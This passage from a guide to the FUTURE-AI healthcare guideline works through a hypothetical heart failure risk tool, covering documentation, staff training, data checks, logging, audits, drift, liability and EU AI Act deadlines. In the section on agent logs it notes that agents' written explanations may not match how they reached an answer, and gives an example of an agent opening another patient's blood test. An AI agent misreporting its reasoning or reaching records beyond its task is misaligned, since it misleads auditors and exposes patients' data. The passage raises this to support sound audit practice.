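A single leaflet for patients and professionals will be hard to write, because the heart failure patients in the co-design workshop wanted words and clear next steps, while a physician needs to know how often the tool is wrong. The team will probably need two leaflets. Each also has to state which version of the tool each result belongs to. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of a mammography model, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5%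 of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Although version 2.1 looks like an improvement, a hospital that buys it is getting a tool that MASAI did not test.

Lekadir has since helped to build software for this kind of record-keeping. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI Product Passport, an open-source web platform developed in a European project on heart failure. Developers use it to record the purpose of a study, the origin and preparation of the data, the training and evaluation of the model, and where and how it runs. People in different roles fill in different parts, so a data engineer, for example, describes the data and a quality assurance specialist produces the final passport. A log records who changed what and when, and a software library can submit details automatically while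 a model is training. Users can export the passport as a PDF and choose how much detail to include.

The published example is a model that predicts whether people with chronic heart failure will die within a year. Its passport includes a warning against using it for children and a note that it sometimes overestimates the risk for low-risk patients when a measurement of heart function is missing. The list of inputs is just as useful because it defines blood pressure as an average over three years, so a hospital that entered a single reading from the emergency department would be giving the model the wrong input. Other entries are less informative. Under fairness, for example, the developers state that they applied methods against bias across gender and age groups, but not how well these worked.

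Sinaci and colleagues consulted future users, but they report no usability test of the finished platform. At a workshop in Lisbon, 21 participants answered live polls on questions such as what a passport for clinicians should contain, and the developers simplified the output in response. Polls can't show whether a busy physician would find the warning about children, or how long a data engineer needs to fill in the forms. Usability 4 would be a good guide for testing the passport.

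### How often documentation is missing

Public documentation of tools already on the market has large gaps. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 692 AI devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 98% stated what the device was for, but 62.8% gave no sample size and 77.9% had no demographic data on the patients in the tests. Only 46.1% contained detailed performance results, and only 1.9% linked to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy.

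A hospital that relies on such a summary often can't tell whether anyone tested the device on patients like its own. The companies may have given the regulator more than the public can see, as *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* points out, so missing public information doesn't prove that no test took place. Reporting has improved in places. Muralidharan and colleagues found race or ethnicity in only 3.6% of summaries, while *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 15.5% for devices authorised in 2024. Even then, fewer than a fifth of devices had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

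Research papers also have documentation gaps. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* (Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent, 2024) reviewed 36 studies that used AI to detect or predict side effects of medicines. It scored each study on the recommendations that FUTURE-AI rates "highly recommended" for proof-of-concept tools, and 32 of the 36 met at least half of them. Yet according to its study-by-study table, only three studies had published their code and only 16 had described in detail how they prepared their data.

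Three studies shared the highest score, 75%. One had published its code and described its data preparation, one had only described its data preparation, and one had done neither. Dimitsaki and colleagues rated code and data preparation separately from the FUTURE-AI criteria and give no separate count for the documentation criterion. Still, a high overall score evidently doesn't guarantee that another team can repeat the work. A hospital checking a tool should ask for the documents and ignore the score.

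### Training the users

Documentation helps only if people understand it. Under Usability 3, developers should provide training materials such as manuals and tutorials, activities such as hands-on sessions, or both. The guideline recommends tailoring these to each group of users, for example with separate modules for specialists, nurses and patients, and offering them in accessible formats and languages. Manuals should cover the tool's limitations and what to do when something goes wrong. The training should also improve users' general understanding of AI and health.

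For the heart failure tool, nurses would practise entering values and learn why they shouldn't enter an old reading from the ambulance sheet. Physicians would learn what "8% within seven days" means, when the screen withholds a result and how to record a different decision. A video may suit night staff who can't attend a workshop, but the team would still need to watch them use the tool to check that they can.

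Lekadir and colleagues cite no study to support this recommendation, and direct evidence that training changes how clinicians use AI is hard to find. The trial in which AI-trained physicians scored lower after wrong advice had no untrained group, so it can't show whether, or how much, the training helped.

The team could test its training by giving it to a random half of the staff first and comparing how the two halves handle simulated cases. It should count the correct recommendations that staff reject as well as the wrong ones they catch. In the earlier example, physicians' review reduced the errors in 1,000 cases from 100 to 85. Suppose training makes the physicians more suspicious, and they overrule 75% of the wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but also 10% of the right ones instead of 5%. They would then miss 25 errors and introduce 90, for a total of 115. Training that consists mainly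 of warnings about AI could easily have this effect.

The guideline's timing is also awkward, because Lekadir and colleagues place training in the deployment phase, after the usability tests and the clinical evaluation. The usability tests measure how long new users take to become competent, which the team can't do without training them. The documentation for the evaluation phase also includes user manuals and training materials. The team should therefore write a first version of these materials before the usability tests and revise it afterwards.

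Test users should also get the same training that ordinary staff will later receive. If a developer spends an hour with each test user and new physicians later get a ten-minute video, the test results will be better than the hospital can expect in daily use.

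## Monitoring, logging and auditing the tool in use

Once the heart failure tool is in daily use, the earlier test results become less reliable because patients, equipment and staff habits keep changing. Four traceability recommendations cover this stage: quality control, auditing, logging and governance. The guideline lists auditing before logging, but a team has to set up the log first because auditors need its records.

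### Checking inputs and outputs

Under Traceability 3, FUTURE-AI recommends software that continuously checks the model's inputs and outputs for missing or out-of-range values, inconsistent units and implausible results. The guideline also suggests a live dashboard of data quality and performance.

Mixed-up units are easy to catch. Some laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times as large. A simple range check will stop a value of 88 when the input should be about 1.0.

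A range check won't catch new laboratory equipment that reads 5% too high, because each reading still looks normal. The team has to compare averages, and the weekly check in its risk management file doesn't cover enough patients to do that reliably. Suppose readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 40% of the average. With 5,000 patients a year, the hospital sees about 96 a week, so the weekly average has a standard error of 40/√96, or about 4%. A 5% rise could easily be chance. After four weeks the standard error is about 2% and the rise is unlikely to be chance, but by then the tool has assessed nearly 400 patients with wrong readings. Patients would be better protected if the laboratory called the team before changing equipment than by any statistical check.

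Output checks flag implausible results, such as a risk of exactly 0% or the same probability for thirty patients in a row. The team must set limits for all these checks, but strict limits produce false warnings. If staff enter ten values for each of 5,000 patients a year and the checks wrongly flag 2% of the correct values, staff will see 1,000 needless warnings a year and may start dismissing them unread.

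Lekadir and colleagues also call for calibrated uncertainty estimates. Risk predictions are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should die or come back within seven days. If 500 patients receive a result near 20% in one year, about 100 of them should have such an event. If 150 do, the real risk in this group is about 30%, and physicians have been sending people home based on risk estimates that were too low. The model may still rank patients correctly, so a measure of ranking alone would miss the problem. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 8% of all patients have an event, a tool that gives everyone 8% is well calibrated but can't help physicians tell which patients are at higher risk.

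### What the log should contain

The team can check calibration only if it knows which patient received which result. Traceability 5 therefore asks for a log of users' actions, the data used, the predictions, the clinical decisions and any problems. For the heart failure tool, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14 | Separating results from before and after a change of equipment |
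| User | Code of the physician on duty | Checking that only physicians opened results |
| Patient | Code 48213 | Finding out what happened to the patient |
| Action | Corrected blood pressure from 12 to 120 | Spotting common typing errors |
| Input data | All values that the model used | Recalculating the result |
| Result | 8% risk within seven days | Checking calibration |
| Clinical decision | Sent home | Counting how often physicians follow the tool |

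Every log entry needs to include the tool's version, which is missing from the guideline's examples. A company can replace the model overnight, and an average across the old and new versions may not be accurate for either.

The guideline's examples include an "anonymised" patient identifier, but if the data were truly anonymous, the team couldn't measure the tool's accuracy. When a patient goes home and dies five days later, the prediction is in the tool's log and the death is in another record, and the audit depends on linking the two. The team therefore needs pseudonymised data, in which each patient has a code and a few authorised people hold the key that connects codes to names. Pseudonymised data are still personal data under EU law, so the hospital has to protect them as such. The hospital also needs a way to learn of deaths at home and visits to other hospitals. Otherwise, the tool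 will seem to have raised false alarms about patients who did get worse.

Lekadir and colleagues recommend encrypting the log, restricting access to authorised staff and plotting usage over time. A fall from 90 results a week to 30 may mean that physicians are abandoning the tool. However, the user codes would let a manager rank physicians by how often they disagree with it. Physicians who fear this may start following the tool to stay out of trouble, which would weaken human oversight. The hospital should therefore agree in advance that the log will be used to evaluate the tool, not physicians.

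### Logs for language models and agents

The fields above suit a model that turns a fixed set of values into one number. A language model takes free text and may answer the same question differently the next day, so its log must also include the full wording of the question, the instructions the developers gave the model, and the answer. A coded patient identifier does little to protect privacy in such a log, because the text may contain the patient's name or an unusual diagnosis.

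Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a log for a language model that answers clinicians' questions from a curated medical library. The log would record the question, the documents the system retrieved, the steps towards the answer and the answer itself. It would also record every change to the library, so that an auditor could find out which edition of a treatment guideline the model had on a given date. Any tampering with the log would leave a trace. The proposal is a design without a prototype, and they list delays and usability among the open problems.

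Agents need even more detailed logs. An agent is an AI system that can choose its next step based on what it has just found, for example by opening another record or running a specialised model. It may therefore take different steps for two similar patients. The log should record each step in order, the software or database the agent used, the result it got back, and any point at which a person approved or stopped an action.

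Many agents also produce a written explanation of their reasoning. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that explanations written afterwards may not match the computation that led to the answer. An auditor should therefore give more weight to recorded actions. If the log shows that the agent opened another patient's blood test, the auditor can check that error even if the explanation sounds sensible. Practical experience is still limited, as only one of the 19 agentic or agent-assisted systems in the paper's comparison had a prospective evaluation.

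### Planning an audit

Quality control finds faulty entries day by day, while the audits in Traceability 4 show whether the tool as a whole has become worse. Lekadir and colleagues suggest an audit every six or twelve months, which may not be often enough if something important changes soon after an audit. The heart failure team could audit every six months and also after any change of equipment, treatment or software.

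The team then chooses what to measure. Examples in the guideline are accuracy, consistency, fairness and data security. The guideline recommends using new data from the local hospital, since good results elsewhere don't show that the tool works on this hospital's patients. The team should also write down in advance which result would make it switch the tool off, because people who have worked on a tool for years will easily find reasons to excuse a bad result.

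The audit should look for data drift and concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as higher laboratory readings or an influx of older patients. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the hospital starts sending a nurse to visit every heart failure patient the day after they go home. Patients are now less likely to be readmitted than earlier patients with the same blood pressure and blood test results, so the model overestimates their risk. Software can detect data drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. The team also needs outcomes to detect concept drift, because it can occur while the inputs stay the same.

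An audit with few outcomes may not show whether the tool's performance has declined. Suppose the tool marks patients above a certain risk as high-risk, and the team expects a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it marks 90% of the patients who go on to have an event. If the first audit finds that it marked 42 of 50 such patients, or 84%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so the tool may have declined badly or not at all. If it marked 168 of 200, also 84%, the interval runs from about 78% to 88%. This interval excludes the expected 90%, which is good evidence of a decline.

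If 8% of 5,000 patients a year have an event, the hospital collects 50 events in under seven weeks and 200 in six months. Checking fairness takes longer because each group has only some of those events. If 20 of the 200 events occurred in patients from a minority group and the tool flagged 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group is about 64% to 95%. With an interval that wide, an audit that "found no difference" between groups would be weak evidence that the tool works equally well for them.

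### When a successful tool looks worse

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so the team can't use it to find out why a figure fell. One possible reason is that the tool is helping.

Suppose the tool marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would have an event under ordinary care. The tool's precision, the share of marked patients who have an event, would be 40%. But physicians act on the warnings, keep these patients in hospital and prevent 20 of the 40 events. The auditor then counts 20 events among the 100 marked patients and measures a precision of 20%, even though the model's predictions of risk under ordinary care were right and 20 patients avoided an event.

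Sensitivity also falls. If another 10 patients had events without a warning, the tool would have flagged 40 of the 50 patients with events under ordinary care (80%) and 20 of 30 after successful treatment (67%). The decline to 168 of 200 in the earlier example could have the same cause.

A team that overlooks this might try to repair the tool by retraining the model on the new outcomes, which could make it dangerous. The retrained model would associate these readings with few events and give these patients lower risk estimates. Physicians would then send more of them home, and the events that treatment had prevented would return.

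To avoid this, the log has to include what physicians did after seeing the result. Even then, comparing treated with untreated patients is risky, because physicians treat the sickest first. The team can make a better comparison during the weeks when it switches the tool off for its trial, by running the model unseen and comparing its predictions with outcomes under ordinary care. Once the trial has shown a benefit, though, switching the tool off just to audit it is hard to justify.

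### Choosing an auditor and updating the tool

Under the guideline, either an internal team or an outside company can audit the tool. Internal staff know about local changes, such as new laboratory equipment, but outsiders have less reason to overlook the tool's faults, unless its manufacturer pays them. A reasonable compromise is for hospital staff to collect the data and for someone outside the team to judge them against the limits set in advance.

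If the audit finds a problem, the team may need to update the model, but often a smaller repair is enough, such as correcting the laboratory readings before they reach the model. Lekadir and colleagues also mention continuous learning, in which the model keeps adjusting to new data. This makes auditing harder, since the model the auditor tests in June may differ from the one physicians used in March.

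Each update to the tool needs its own test. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises ultrasound departments to recheck automated measurements whenever the software version changes. The heart failure team could run the new version alongside the old one for a month with the new output hidden, compare the results, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. Lekadir and colleagues also want managers and clinicians to receive the audit report, and the team to track how the update affects performance and user satisfaction.

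### Roles, errors and compensation

Someone must be responsible for all this work. Under Traceability 6, the hospital assigns risk management, audits, maintenance and supervision to particular people or departments, such as the IT team or a healthcare manager. For the heart failure tool, the list should name the person the laboratory calls before it changes equipment and the person who may switch the tool off at night. Lekadir and colleagues place governance after deployment, but the hospital needs these two roles filled by the tool's first night in use.

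Lekadir and his colleagues also want clear responsibilities for errors among clinicians, healthcare centres, developers and manufacturers, and compensation and support for patients harmed by those errors. Suppose the laboratory announces its new equipment in an email that nobody reads, the tool shows a risk of 4% instead of 9%, and a patient goes home and dies. The physician made the decision, the hospital ignored the email, and the manufacturer sold a tool that didn't detect the change. If liability is individual, the family may have to establish which of them was at fault. Under a collective arrangement, such as a shared fund, the family could be compensated first and the organisations could divide the cost afterwards.

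Lekadir and colleagues don't choose between these models. They admit in the BMJ that liability "is yet to be addressed", including who should perform audits and who should answer for errors. According to Elnaeem, medico-legal analyses consistently place responsibility on the human operator and the supervising clinician, though the details differ between countries. That would be a poor solution in the example, because the physician couldn't see the laboratory's change, while the hospital and the manufacturer could both have prevented the error.

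EU law is becoming clearer about the manufacturer's responsibility. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't specify how a hospital and its physicians should share responsibility for using a sound tool badly.

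### What EU and US law require

The EU's AI Act turns much of the traceability principle into law for "high-risk" systems. These systems must log events automatically, and both their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Suppliers must also monitor their systems after sale. A hospital that keeps only the legal minimum would have too few logs for an annual audit, so it could not fully carry out Traceability 4.

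As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date might apply to a tool that helps decide who gets a bed. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has been published.

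The duties could still change. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where it will limit some of them, possibly including automatic logging, because product law already gives equal protection. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the medical device rules and the list that links them to the AI Act. Meanwhile, manufacturers have to follow existing device law, which includes clinical follow-up after sale.

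Under the AI Act, whether a medical device is high risk generally depends on whether the AI is itself a device, or a safety component of one, and whether the device needs an outside assessment. The BMJ text therefore overstates the Act's scope by saying that it classifies "all AI tools in healthcare" as high risk. Software that plans staff holidays, for example, is used in healthcare but is not a medical device. Elnaeem writes more accurately that "most" medical or clinical AI is high risk, as do Alu and Oluwadare. The heart failure tool would very probably be classified as high risk if a company sold it, since it informs decisions on which lives depend.

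Lekadir and colleagues also write that current regulations "prevent post release modifications", because a change would invalidate the manufacturer's original validation. This claim was already too broad for the United States when the guideline came out, because a manufacturer there can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects it expects. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists final FDA guidance on such plans and similar guidance in Taiwan.

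The AI Act has a narrower provision of this kind. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the supplier planned and documented for the first assessment don't require a new assessment. But medical device law has its own rules on changes, so the complaint in the BMJ is still partly justified in Europe.

Under the transition rules, a high-risk tool already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This could discourage manufacturers from updating an ageing model, although Traceability 4 would require an update. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

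### Whether small hospitals can do this work

FUTURE-AI acknowledges that following the guideline may be expensive, and that the cost could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. It suggests sharing the cost but does not estimate it.

Besides the cost, small hospitals have too few patients to audit a tool quickly, and a larger budget can't fix that. A hospital with 500 heart failure patients a year, 8% of whom have an event, would record 40 events a year and need five years to reach the 200 in the audit example. By then, the model, the patients and the treatments would all have changed.

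Ten such hospitals could reach 200 events in six months by pooling their data. But a pooled audit can hide a local failure. If sensitivity is 90% in nine hospitals and drops to 60% in the tenth, the average is still 87%. Each hospital therefore also needs its own checks on inputs. These take less effort because software can run most of them, and nobody has to wait for outcomes.

A small hospital could reasonably run automatic input and output checks, keep a log that includes the tool's version, and name one person who can switch the tool off. A regional network or the manufacturer could do the outcome audits and send each hospital its own figures. Public funding would help, because a manufacturer has little commercial reason to look for faults in its own product. The 2026 changes to the AI Act simplify quality management for small companies that supply high-risk AI, but a small hospital that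 buys a tool still has to monitor it.

Some clinics won't manage even this much. Whether they should still use AI depends partly on how quickly errors show up and on what care patients would get otherwise. A midwife who doubts an AI reading of an ultrasound scan may be able to send the woman to a specialist the same week, and without the tool there might be no scan at all. The heart failure tool is harder to justify in such a clinic. Its errors appear only after patients have gone home, so staff may never learn of them if nobody collects the outcomes.
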